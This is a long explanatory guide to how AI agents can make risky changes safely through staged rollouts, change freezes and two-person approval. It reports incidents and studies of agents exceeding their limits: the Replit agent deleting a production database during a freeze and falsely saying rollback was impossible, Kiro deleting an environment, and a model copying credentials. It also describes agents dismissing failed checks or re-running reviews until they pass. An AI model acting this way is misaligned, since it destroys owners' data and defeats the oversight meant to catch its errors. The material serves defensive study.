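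The agent then does a dry run. It computes all 10,000 new numbers and stores them in a separate table, and a short program checks them against the criterion. Google calls this a two-phase mutation, in which the first phase only proposes changes and the second applies those that passed. Perhaps 60 proposals fail because the customers live in Ireland and the agent has given them a British prefix. The agent can correct the rule and repeat the dry run before changing any customer's record.

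The agent then changes ten real records that differ from one another as much as possible. They might include an Irish number, a landline, a number with an extension and one already in international form. Staff accounts, if there are any, are a good choice because a colleague will forgive a missing text. The agent then waits until the texting program has used the new numbers. This is the first stage at which it could discover a problem such as the program rejecting the plus sign.

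The next batch is 300 records chosen at random, because the first 300 in the table would probably be the oldest customers. Google's method is to hash each customer's ID, which turns it into an effectively random number, and select the customers whose numbers fall in a chosen range. The same ID always gives the same number, so the agent can work out in a later session which customers were in the batch.

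The remaining 9,690 customers are the control group, which the agent needs because some texts fail even without the change. If 2% normally fail, about six of the 300 will fail even if the change works perfectly. A fault that breaks another 1% adds three failures, which is hard to distinguish from chance, so the agent should read each failure's error message as well as count the failures. An "invalid number" error is probably related to the change, unlike "phone switched off".

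If the 300 are clean, the agent can change 2,000 more and then the last 7,690. A fault that slipped past the 300 probably affects fewer than 1% of records, so it would damage at most about 20 of the 2,000. If those are clean too, the fault probably affects fewer than about 0.13% of records, or about ten of the final 7,690. Changing all 9,690 remaining records right after the 300 could have damaged up to about 97.

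The stop condition belongs in the script that makes the changes, because a script can write thousands of records before the agent reads any output. The script should halt at the first record that fails an immediate check, such as a comparison of the digits. The next stage begins only if the slower checks, such as the texts, pass. If either kind of check fails, the agent stops, restores the affected numbers from the saved copies and reports what it found.

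This is too much work for many tasks. *Verify Risky Changes With Canaries*, a short rule written for AI agents, advises against "canary ceremony" when a failure would be local and cheap to revert. If the 10,000 numbers were in a scratch copy that nobody else used, the agent could change them all at once and check the result.

### Changes that cannot be divided

Some changes cannot be tried on a small portion first. For example, an agent that has to drop a database table cannot drop 1% of it to find out what depends on the rest.

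Instead of dropping a table, the agent can often make a weaker change that it can undo. Renaming the table makes any program that still needs it fail with a clear error, and renaming it back restores service in seconds. Renaming affects every program that reads the table at once, so it limits how long the damage lasts but not how many programs it affects. Better still, the agent can stage the change by withdrawing access from one program at a time, starting with the least important. Both methods could interrupt somebody's work, so the agent needs the owner's consent.

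An agent can also run the new version beside the old one. *Verify With Canaries Before Cutover* describes an agent that has to update the program it uses to access a machine remotely. If it replaces the only working copy and the new one fails, it locks itself out. A careful agent installs the new program under a separate identity, confirms that it can log in that way, and only then replaces the original.

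When none of this is possible, the agent can rehearse on a copy, but that is only a test, and a person has to make additional checks. Coucke and colleagues describe a Google policy that sorts changes to batch jobs into four safety levels, from those that affect the entire dataset in one run to those that spread gradually and automatically. The lower the level, the more checks a person must make before the change goes ahead.

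### Faults that appear after the session

Google recommends that a canary last at least as long as one unit of the system's work. That may be a few seconds for a website, but it is a month for a monthly invoice run and a year for a table used only in a yearly report. An agent's session will usually end before a month-long or year-long canary does.

The agent can still choose where to stop. If the texting program runs overnight, the agent should end the day with 300 numbers changed, not 10,000, and leave the remaining stages to a scheduled job or a later session. A fault that shows up at 3 a.m. will then affect at most 310 customers. The agent's handoff note should name the check that must pass before anyone continues.

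Sometimes the agent can make the slow event happen sooner, for example by asking the owner to run the nightly job now on only the changed records. It should first check that an extra run is harmless, since the job could text or bill customers twice. No practical observation period is long enough to cover a yearly report, so the agent can instead search the code for anything that reads the table and ask the owner what else uses it. It should keep the saved copy until the report has run.

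### Samples that miss the fault

A test sample can be large enough and still miss a fault, as happened at CrowdStrike. Testing more rules with a wildcard in the 21st position would not have exposed the missing input.

Random selection protects against accidental bias, but it is an inefficient way to test rare cases that the agent already knows about. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 phone numbers have an extension. A random sample of 300 has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them, but the agent can guarantee this by picking one deliberately. The example therefore starts with a few varied records, chosen to reveal problems the agent can imagine, and then takes a random batch to find others.

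Caution can also make a sample less representative. Coucke and colleagues mention teams that keep large business customers out of the early stages, but those customers may have the most unusual data. Google suggests inviting some of them to opt in. A canary that runs at four in the morning will also miss faults that appear only under heavy load. An agent should list the kinds of record and the conditions its sample leaves out, then either add them or tell the owner what is missing.

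### Half-migrated data

A staged rollout deliberately leaves a system in a mixed state, which may be worse than either the old state or the new one. Suppose an agent is converting a shop's prices from pounds to pence and its session ends halfway. A price of 500 could then mean £500 or £5. Converting phone numbers to international format is safer because a plus sign marks the ones already converted.

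AWS looks for this problem before production. It runs one machine with new code beside machines with the old code, partly to check whether the new code writes data that the old code can't read. An agent can take a similar precaution by first making sure that every program accepts both forms. For the prices, it could write the pence into a new column, move the programs over one by one, and then remove the old column, so that the system works at every stage.

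The agent should also expect interruptions. Google recommends checkpointing, which means regularly saving a record of completed work so that a later run can continue from there. It also recommends writes that have the same effect however often they run. For example, repeating "multiply the price by 100" is dangerous, while repeating "set the price in pence to 500" is harmless. Before starting, the agent should decide whether to finish or reverse the job if it is interrupted, and record the decision where the next session will find it.

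If the programs can't handle a mixture of converted and unconverted data, in many databases the agent can apply the whole conversion as a single transaction, which either completes or leaves everything as it was. This avoids a half-migrated state, but the agent can no longer convert a small part of the data first as a canary.

### An agent that marks its own work

An agent biased toward finishing its task can dismiss a failed canary. For example, it might attribute three invalid numbers out of 300 to "known issues with old data" and continue the rollout. Such explanations are sometimes right, and the agent can test them against the control group. If unchanged records fail just as often with the same error, the change is probably not the cause. Without that evidence, the agent should stop the rollout.

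*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* deals with a harder version of this problem, in which agents decide whether to keep changes to their own prompts and tools. It requires the criteria to be fixed before any results arrive. It also requires fresh data after every revision, because a sample that guided a correction can't confirm it. If the agent fixes its phone-number rule after three failures, it needs to test the new rule on another 300 records, because a pass on the same 300 may only show that it has handled those three.

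The paper also recommends measuring how lenient the evaluator is by comparing its scores with those of a separate reference procedure. Its evidence comes from a simulation, not a trial with real agents, but the idea is easy to apply. The agent can copy 20 records into a scratch table, damage each in a different way and run its check on them. If the check catches 14, then v is about 0.7 for faults of those kinds, and finding a fault that affects 1% of records with 95% probability takes about 430 records instead of 300. If the check catches none, the agent should repair it before changing any customer's record.

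The agent will only plant errors it can think of, so planting errors doesn't replace an independent check. A colleague could supply a few damaged records, or the team could keep a collection from past incidents. The report should also give the raw results, including every failure the agent dismissed and why, so the owner can disagree before the next stage starts.

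## Freeze windows

A freeze window is a period when an organisation allows no changes to a running system, not even a careful staged rollout. An agent can obey one without help, since it only has to refrain from making changes. Yet one of the best-known accidents with a coding agent happened during a freeze.

### What a freeze contains

A usable freeze has a period, a scope, a list of exceptions and a person who may lift it. Suppose an online shop announces:

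"Nobody may change checkout, payments or their databases from 18:00 on 20 December to 09:00 on 2 January, London time. Security fixes and outage repairs may go ahead if the head of operations approves. She can also end the freeze early."

An agent with this text in its context can work out that it may still correct the staff handbook but that speeding up a slow payment query on Christmas Eve has to wait.

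Many freezes are vague. "Code freeze" can mean that nobody may edit the code, or that people may edit it but not release it, and it is often unclear whether the freeze also covers data. An agent in doubt should assume the broader restriction applies until someone with authority narrows it.

### Why organisations freeze, and error budgets

Teams freeze changes over holidays because few people are around to notice or repair a fault. They also freeze changes before big events, when a fault would do far more harm than usual. Prime Video stops deployments around live broadcasts for this reason. A freeze can also follow recent failures, when more changes would probably make the system worse.

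Google quantifies the third reason with an error budget. A service has a service level objective (SLO), such as "99.9% of requests succeed", and its error budget is 1 minus the SLO, here 0.1%. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) applies this to an imaginary game service. If the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. If it has exceeded its budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes, including data changes, until the service is back within its target. Only security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority bugs are exempt. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation.

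With even traffic, a complete outage would use up the budget in about 40 minutes, and a release that made 5% of requests fail would use it up in about 13 hours.

Under Google's general advice, the freeze can also end when the budget resets each month. An outage on the 30th then causes a freeze of a day or so, while the same outage on the 2nd could cause one of nearly a month. Under Thurgood's rolling window, the date of the outage doesn't affect the length of the freeze. For services with targets above 99.99%, Google suggests resetting the budget each quarter, because their monthly budget is only about four minutes of downtime.

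Under either version, recent failures determine whether changes may continue, so the people who want new features don't have to argue each time with the people who answer for outages. An agent can miss this kind of freeze more easily than a holiday freeze, because it begins when a measurement crosses a threshold. That may happen halfway through a task, and the agent's own change may have caused it.

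### Whether freezes make later releases riskier

The usual objection to a freeze is that work continues and the changes pile up, as Kurup and colleagues observed at Prime Video. DORA and the FCA indirectly support this objection, since both found that smaller, more frequent releases go better.

Suppose a team finishes ten changes a day and freezes releases for ten working days, so that 100 changes are waiting at the end. At ING's average rate, two or three of them would cause a serious incident whether the team released them one at a time or together. But if the team releases them together, engineers have to find the faulty changes among all 100, and rolling back the release also removes the good ones. Any of the 4,950 possible pairs of changes might also conflict.

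Most of that extra risk comes from the large release after the freeze, which a team can avoid by releasing the backlog in small pieces. Small releases don't remove the delay or the temptation to rush work in before the freeze. Google accepts that freezes have drawbacks. Thurgood calls halting change "undesirable", and Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a last resort when existing reliability work has not been enough. A holiday freeze is simpler to defend because it moves the risk to a day when people are at work.

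Agents could make the backlog of changes that builds up during a freeze much bigger, because a single agent can prepare dozens in that time. The agent should keep the changes separate and make sure each can be undone on its own. It should also check each change against the current system before applying it, since a fix prepared on 21 December may no longer suit the system on 2 January.

### The Replit incident of July 2025

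Replit is a platform where people build software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, who is not a programmer, founded SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025), a chronology drawn from Lemkin's posts, reports that he began building an app on Replit on 10 July 2025. By 13 July the agent had added invented people to the app's database and overwritten the database without asking.

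Lemkin tried to stop this with instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes a directive that there were to be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and Lemkin referred to a "code and action freeze". *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, from his company SaaStr, counts eleven warnings in capital letters and ties them to the freeze. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) places his remark about the eleven warnings straight after a passage on 4,000 fictional records, so some may have been about fake data. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the freeze covered or whether it was still in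 the agent's context.

On 18 July Lemkin found the production database empty. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and it said that it had and that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July he reported that the rollback had worked. The next day he tried to freeze the code again, and by his account the agent broke the freeze within seconds, in their first exchange of the morning.

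According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable. He also said that Replit had backups and had heard users' complaints about code freezes.

Much of the rest comes from messages that the agent wrote when Lemkin questioned it.

| Statement | Where it comes from | How far to trust it |
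|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted production data | Lemkin and Replit's chief executive | Well supported |
| A freeze was in force | Lemkin; the agent agreed when asked | Likely, though its wording is unpublished |
| The loss covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | The agent's message, which SaaStr repeats | Plausible, and Lemkin could count the restored records |
| Rollback was impossible | The agent | False |
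| The agent "panicked" when queries came back empty | The agent | The log could confirm the empty queries, but not the panic |
| The damage rated 95 out of 100 | The agent, when asked for a score | Not a measurement |

SaaStr's own account presents panic as the established cause, but the agent's claim that it panicked deserves no more trust than the PocketOS confession. Masad's words suggest a more ordinary explanation, though they don't prove it. Development and production shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised, so a routine development command would have emptied the live data.

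The false statement about rollback could have done more harm than the deletion, because it nearly persuaded Lemkin that the data was gone. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, while The Stack found that the public quick-start guide already described a rollback that included the database. Lemkin called the answer a lie, but a model with no information about backups can also give a confident wrong answer without intending to deceive, and it isn't possible to tell from the published messages which happened. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the claim. Some records still have the outcome wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry, lists "permanent data loss".

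Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases, and people now move changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The company also improved rollback and gave the agent access to its documentation. Plushcap's *Introducing Plan Mode* summarises a planning mode that Replit launched later, in which the agent can discuss a project but cannot alter its code. SaaStr doubted that such a mode would enforce a freeze. Separate databases would probably have saved Lemkin's data even if the agent had been no better at obeying freezes.

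### Finding out that a freeze exists

People learn of a freeze from a meeting, an email or a colleague's remark, but an agent sees none of these unless somebody adds them to its context. Before its first change to a shared system, an agent should therefore check wherever the organisation announces freezes, such as a change calendar or a status page for the error budget. If it finds no such place, it can ask about freezes in the same message as its other questions.

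During a long task, an agent should check before each stage whether a freeze has started, because a task that begins at 16:00 may still be running when a freeze starts at 18:00. The check needs to account for time zones. The agent should also work out whether the whole job will finish before the freeze. A four-day rollout that starts two days before a holiday freeze will stop halfway, leaving half the servers on each version until the freeze ends.

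### Keeping a freeze in force

An agent can forget a freeze instruction it has read. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), which classifies the ways agents fail on long tasks, gives forgetting "never modify production" as an example. The instruction may be lost when the context fills up, or it may remain there but have less influence than newer material.

Compaction is the best-studied route. Wang and colleagues, whose inbox experiment showed agents deleting email after compaction, also tested 126 constraints that people had written into real requests for code changes. No summarising method kept more than 28.6% of them. In one set of agent sessions, about 90% of added constraints survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but far fewer survived at 100,000.

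Emphasis helped somewhat. One summariser kept 38% of constraints introduced with the words "This is an important constraint", compared with 24% without them. Repeating a constraint also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 turns. Giving a warning eleven times in capitals may therefore work better than giving it once, but it may still fail.

When a summary omits a freeze, the agent usually can't tell by rereading it. Salle and colleagues checked 269 constraints from real coding sessions and found only three that the summary contradicted. The other lost constraints were left out.

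*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break a task's limits when a summary leaves them out. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, ran through 1,800 simulated tasks, each with a permitted way to finish. In some runs the summary omitted the limits, and in some the environment included a tool that would break them. In a comparison across four kinds of task, agents broke the limits in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them.

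The 87% needs careful interpretation because the researchers deliberately removed the limits and chose four kinds of task in which violations were already common. An agent can hardly obey a rule it has no way of knowing. The figure does show how readily these agents took serious actions, such as rolling back a production system, when nothing in their context gave permission. An agent that looks for consent before a serious change would often have stopped even without the rule.

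Agents also sometimes broke limits that were still in their context. In the first and largest of the studies, this happened in 9.33% of the 300 runs where they had the chance, though it never happened in a later set of 250 runs on other tasks. In one task from the first study, which closely resembles a freeze, an agent preparing a software release encountered an order to stop. Agents broke the limits in 45 of the 100 runs where publishing was still possible, counting runs with and without the limits in context.

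Lemkin's experience fits either explanation. His warnings may have dropped out of the context, or the agent may have had them and acted anyway. The second breach came within seconds, so gradual forgetting is a less likely cause of it, unless the new session had started without the freeze instruction.

An agent that keeps its task's limits in a file should add the freeze there, and the entry needs more than the word "freeze":

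"In her message of 18 December, the head of operations barred changes to checkout, payments and their databases until 09:00 London time on 2 January, except for security fixes and outage repairs that she approves."

The note needs the end date so that a later session doesn't obey the freeze into February, and the source so that the session can check whether somebody has lifted it. If the note is missing after a compaction, the agent should look up the original announcement again, because the freeze may still be in effect.

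### Commands that look harmless, and errors that invite repair

A freeze allows reading, but some commands that sound like reading or testing make changes. In the PostgreSQL database, EXPLAIN shows how a command would run, while EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs it, so putting EXPLAIN ANALYZE before a DELETE deletes the rows. Starting an application can apply pending changes to its database. Many test suites empty their database before each run. The Register reports that Lemkin found Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test would not delete a database.

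During a freeze, an agent should work out what each command would change before running it. If it doesn't know, it should treat the command as a change or run it on a copy outside the frozen system.

An agent is more tempted to break a freeze when it sees an error, because its training rewards fixing things. Suppose a query on a frozen database returns no customers. The agent may have connected to the wrong database or written the wrong filter, or the customers may really be gone. It can check all three possibilities with read-only operations. If the data is gone, the agent should report that at once and prepare a restoration for the owner to approve, because restoring might overwrite remaining evidence or data.

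If the agent discovers that it has broken the freeze itself, it should stop, list the exact commands it ran and say how to undo them. Google advises engineers to roll back a bad rollout before diagnosing it. An agent can follow that advice during a freeze if the owner agreed to that rollback beforehand, but an improvised repair would be a second unauthorised change.

### Hard cases

Suppose the maintainers of a software library publish a security fix on 27 December, in the middle of the shop's freeze. Both of Google's policies exempt security fixes, and so does the shop's, but the agent still needs the head of operations to approve the change. It also has to check what the update contains, because a release labelled "security" may also contain new features, which the exemption doesn't cover. The agent can isolate the fix, test it on a copy and tell her whether attackers are already using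 the vulnerability. If the freeze had no exemption for security fixes, the agent would make the same preparations and ask whoever has the authority to lift the freeze. If an attack is in progress, the emergency procedure applies.

A freeze also applies to changes made by jobs the agent scheduled earlier. Suppose the agent set up a nightly program to convert 2,000 customer records, and a freeze begins on the third night. Ideally, the agent will have set up the program to check for a freeze before each batch. If it didn't, it should tell the owner and pause the job after the current batch, provided the system works with a mixture of old and new records. If pausing would leave the data unusable, the owner must decide whether to grant an exception or reverse the conversion. The agent should leave other people's scheduled jobs alone, since stopping a nightly backup, for example, would increase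 the risk of losing data.

Sometimes the only sign of a freeze is a comment in a settings file, such as "do not touch until after launch", with no date or name. It may be three years old. But pausing usually costs little and needs no authority. If a delay costs $50 and breaking a real freeze would cost $5,000 on average, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance that the freeze is real exceeds 1%. The agent should wait, ask the person responsible for the system and get on with other work. An unsigned comment that a freeze is *over* deserves much less trust, because acting on it requires authority and anyone who can edit the file could have written it.

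The most common case is probably a user forgetting her own freeze. On Monday she tells the agent to change nothing in production until Thursday. On Tuesday she writes, "The signup form is broken, can you fix it?" She may be making an exception, or she may want the fix ready for Thursday. Wang and colleagues treat a constraint as in force until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. Her message doesn't clearly change or end the freeze. The agent can write and test the fix on a copy, then ask, "The fix is ready, but your freeze runs until Thursday. Shall I make an exception and apply it now?" If a colleague had set the freeze, the agent would have to ask him, because her approval would not be enough.

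A vaguer message leaves even more unclear. In the inbox experiment, the user's messages after compaction only said things like "continue". That gave the agent a reason to resume its task of suggesting deletions, but no permission to delete anything.

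## Two-person rules

The person in charge of a freeze can lift it alone. For a few especially dangerous acts, organisations use a two-person rule, which requires two separate, authorised parties to agree before the act can happen, however senior either of them is.

Several familiar practices resemble a two-person rule but provide less protection. A manager's approval authorizes a change, but the manager may still be able to make the same change alone, which a two-person rule would prevent. Code review, in which a colleague reads a proposed edit to a program, works as a two-person rule only if the deployment system blocks unreviewed code. Even then, it doesn't cover commands typed directly into a production server. An engineer who checks her own work repeatedly doesn't satisfy the rule either, because no second person is involved.

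### Where the rule comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) described the classic computing version of the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and called it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people each give the correct command.

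The US military applies the two-person rule to any access to a nuclear weapon, not just to firing one. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised procedure. So a guard who can't follow the technician's work doesn't count as the second person.

*Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book from Google, calls the same idea multi-party authorisation. An employee requests a sensitive action through a tool, which carries it out only after a colleague approves. The colleague may catch a mistake. An attacker who has stolen one account has to get past a second person, and a dishonest employee has to deceive or recruit one.

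These three dangers, error, a compromised account and an insider, all have counterparts when an agent makes the change. The agent can misidentify its target. An attacker can steal the agent's credentials or mislead it with a prompt injection. The agent can also misuse access it legitimately holds, as GPT-5.6 Sol did at OpenAI when it copied credentials between machines.

Adkins and colleagues also describe a weakness of the rule in large companies. Both parties usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can break into one can often break into the other. Google therefore requires a further approval from a separate, locked-down mobile device. Two AI models may similarly share weaknesses.

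### The Kiro case

AWS's Kiro agent reportedly deleted and recreated an environment in the company's December 2025 outage. Two sides, each with a stake in the matter, later gave accounts of who should have approved the change.

The Financial Times relied on anonymous Amazon employees. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, a second person normally had to approve such changes, but the engineers involved needed no approval.

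In a rebuttal published in February 2026, Amazon said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". TechTarget points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. The newspaper had also reported a second incident. Amazon called the claim that this incident affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

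If the newspaper's sources are right, a second sign-off was normal practice, but nothing enforced it for this engineer or for the agent, which had his permissions. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address this directly, but its remedy fits the sources' account. After the incident, the company made peer review mandatory for production access, which would have added little if this access had already required it. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the requirement covers access by an agent.

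Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless the user configures it otherwise. This is useful, but it isn't a two-person rule, because the request goes to the engineer who started the agent and whose permissions it uses. She may catch the agent's mistakes, but no second person checks her decision, and an attacker who has taken over her login can approve the request himself.

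It is unclear how far Amazon has extended the rule since then. After Amazon's retail site had outages in March 2026, NDTV cited a report that engineers had to get two people to review their work before changing code. Amazon disputed reports of new approval requirements for engineers when Fortune (2026) asked about them.

### Why the second party has to be independent

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a certain kind of fault with probability m. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability m². If m is 10%, 1% of such faults get past both.

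Real reviewers' misses usually go together to some extent, because some faults are hard for everybody and because the reviewers may have read the same misleading document. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when one reviewer's miss reveals nothing about the other's, and 1 when they always miss the same faults. A miss is a yes-or-no event with variance m(1 − m), and the correlation is the excess of joint misses over m², divided by that variance. Rearranging gives

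P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

With m at 10%, the formula gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Faults that get past both | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still removes almost half of the remaining faults. But an organisation that assumed independence would expect a tenfold improvement and get less than a twofold one.

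The formula also holds m fixed, but adding a second reviewer can raise it. If each reviewer relaxes because the other will be checking, and misses 32% of faults instead of 10%, about 10% of faults get past both even when their misses are independent (0.32 × 0.32), which is no better than one careful reviewer working alone.

An agent that needs a second party could reread its own plan, start a fresh session of the same model, consult a different model, or send a person a summary. These substitutes are all quicker than finding a colleague who has their own access to the system.

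### An agent rereading its own plan

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared several ways for a model to review its own work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed each piece, either in the session that produced it or in a fresh session containing only the finished piece.

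The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of planted errors a review found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error. Reviews in the original session scored 27.1% and reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session, with the first review still visible, scored 21.7%, clearly worse than a review in a fresh session.

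An earlier version of this preprint reported that review in a fresh session beat a single review in the original session. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, and excluded that run because nobody could confirm that a model had produced them. Without that run, the advantage was no longer significant. The other records from these reviews also lack the model's raw output, so the results need independent replication.

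Older evidence is less favourable to rereading. According to Song's summary, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested 14 open-source models that don't reason at length before answering. The models often failed to correct an error in their own output but corrected the same error when it came from outside. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%. Newer models may have partly overcome this.

One careful rereading probably helps with slips and takes little effort, but a second rereading in the same session seems to add mostly noise. Neither can correct a false belief that the plan depends on, such as a mistake about which environment a volume belongs to.

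### A fresh session of the same model

A fresh session has not seen the agent's earlier reasoning, so it is less likely to defend that reasoning. Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), measured how many planted errors two reviews find between them. Two fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7%, while a single one averaged 27.1% in the first experiment.

Song does not calculate ρ, but these numbers allow a rough estimate. One session misses 72.9% of the errors. If two sessions missed errors independently, together they would find about 46.9%. They actually find 42.7%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.2.

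That is lower than one might expect from two copies of one model, and it suggests that correlation was the smaller problem in this test. Removing it entirely would have gained about four percentage points, while more than half of the errors would still have escaped because each review found so few. (The true detection rates may be somewhat higher, since a program matched complaints to errors by location and keywords and could have missed some matches.)

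However, 0.2 probably understates the correlation that matters for an agent's own changes. Song planted the errors, so they didn't arise from the model's own misconceptions. If an agent wrongly believes that a database command is read-only, another session of the same model is likely to believe it too. Neither preprint compares the mistakes a model makes on its own with the mistakes its copy fails to notice.

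Who starts the fresh session also matters. If the agent writes the reviewer's prompt, reads its verdict and decides what to do about it, the review is part of the agent's own work. The agent could also repeat the review until the change passes. If each session has a 70% chance of rejecting a bad change, and the sessions' answers are independent, the chance that at least one of five approves it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A rejection therefore has to stand until somebody other than the agent resolves it.

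### A different model

In the follow-up, one review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, significantly more than the 42.7% found by two Claude reviews. But the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so some or all of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at finding these errors rather than from its being different from Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. All of these pairs missed more than 40% of the errors.

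Larger studies of model errors give reasons to doubt that using models from different developers ensures independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

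The 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong on the same question. Agreement on wrong answers is still a bad sign in a reviewer. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another, the grader accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated models less accurate than it was. A reviewer that shares the agent's misconception would approve the agent's change for the same reason.

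More recent models show the same tendency, though its strength varies. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with five attempts at each question. They scored each pair of models on how often both gave the same wrong answer, on a scale from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (the maximum).

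They then asked whether the models' ordinary writing could predict this score. They measured how much two models' answers to open-ended prompts had in common with a file-compression program, which shrinks similar texts more when they are compressed together than separately. Pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged 0.167, and pairs with the least similar averaged 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference (0.141 against 0.139). An organisation could use this method to choose a reviewing model, but even the least similar pairs shared errors more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou did not test whether such pairs catch more faults when reviewing each other's work.

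### A vote is weaker than a veto

An agent could also poll several models and follow the majority, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests that the majority can be wrong because models often make the same mistakes. Fifteen models answered legal questions, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

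So on many questions, some model had the right answer but the others outvoted it. A two-person rule avoids this because one refusal is enough to stop the act, but it also raises more false alarms. In Song's first experiment, a fresh session made about 4.5 complaints per piece, of which 3.1 matched no planted error (though some of these may have been real faults). If every complaint stopped a change, little would get done, so somebody has to decide which ones matter, and an agent that dismisses objections to its own change has taken over the second party's role.

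Model reviewers may catch more errors if the request is specific. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) had two models write nearly 10,000 reviews and checked them against 145 injected errors. The models caught a small fraction of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and about twice as many when the prompt included one sentence telling them to verify. "Check that every machine on this list appears in the user's message" is probably a better request than "please review this plan".

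### A person who sees only the agent's summary

Unlike a second model, a person can hold authority, answer for her decision and know things that nobody wrote down. But if the agent decides what she sees, she may miss the same faults the agent did because the agent's summary doesn't contain them.

Suppose an agent misses 10% of faults, and in half of those cases its summary also omits the fact that would reveal the fault. The reviewer can't catch those. If she misses 10% of the other faults the agent missed, then 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 5.5%, of all faults get past both. That equals the result for a correlation of 0.5 in the table above, even though she is capable and thinks quite differently from the agent.

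One of Amazon's retail incidents involved "an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", according to a company statement quoted by Fortune. There were two parties, but the engineer relied on the agent, and the agent relied on the wiki. Checking the date of the wiki page might have prevented the mistake.

People also skip checks that they know they should make. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool. In the survey, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Frequent approval requests make this worse by causing fatigue.

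### How the substitutes compare

All of these measurements concern errors. There is less to measure for compromised accounts and insiders, where the comparison depends mainly on who controls what. The grades below are judgements.

| Second party | Agent's error | Attacker controls the agent | Agent misuses its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, rereading | Catches some slips | No protection | No protection |
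| Fresh session of the same model | Catches some faults | Little, if the agent starts the session | Little |
| Different model | Catches more, if it is capable | Some, if it has its own login and instructions | Some |
| Person who sees only a summary | Catches what the summary reveals | Little | Little |
| Person with her own access to the system | Good | Good | Good |

A reviewing model also needs protection from the text that misled the agent. If an attacker has hidden an instruction in a log file and both models read the file, both may follow the instruction.

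### What an agent can do

An agent can do much of the work that a two-person rule involves. Suppose a company requires two people to agree before anyone deletes customer records. Maria, who runs customer support, asks an agent to delete the accounts that customers closed last year. Omar, the database administrator, is the second person who must agree.

The agent finds 43 accounts. If it just tells Omar, truthfully, "43 closed accounts, no logins since January, backup saved," he can only agree or disagree with its conclusion. A more useful request contains Maria's original message, the 43 account numbers, the query that found them, the exact deletion command and the location of the backup. It also lists what the agent has not checked, such as whether the accounts have outstanding refunds.

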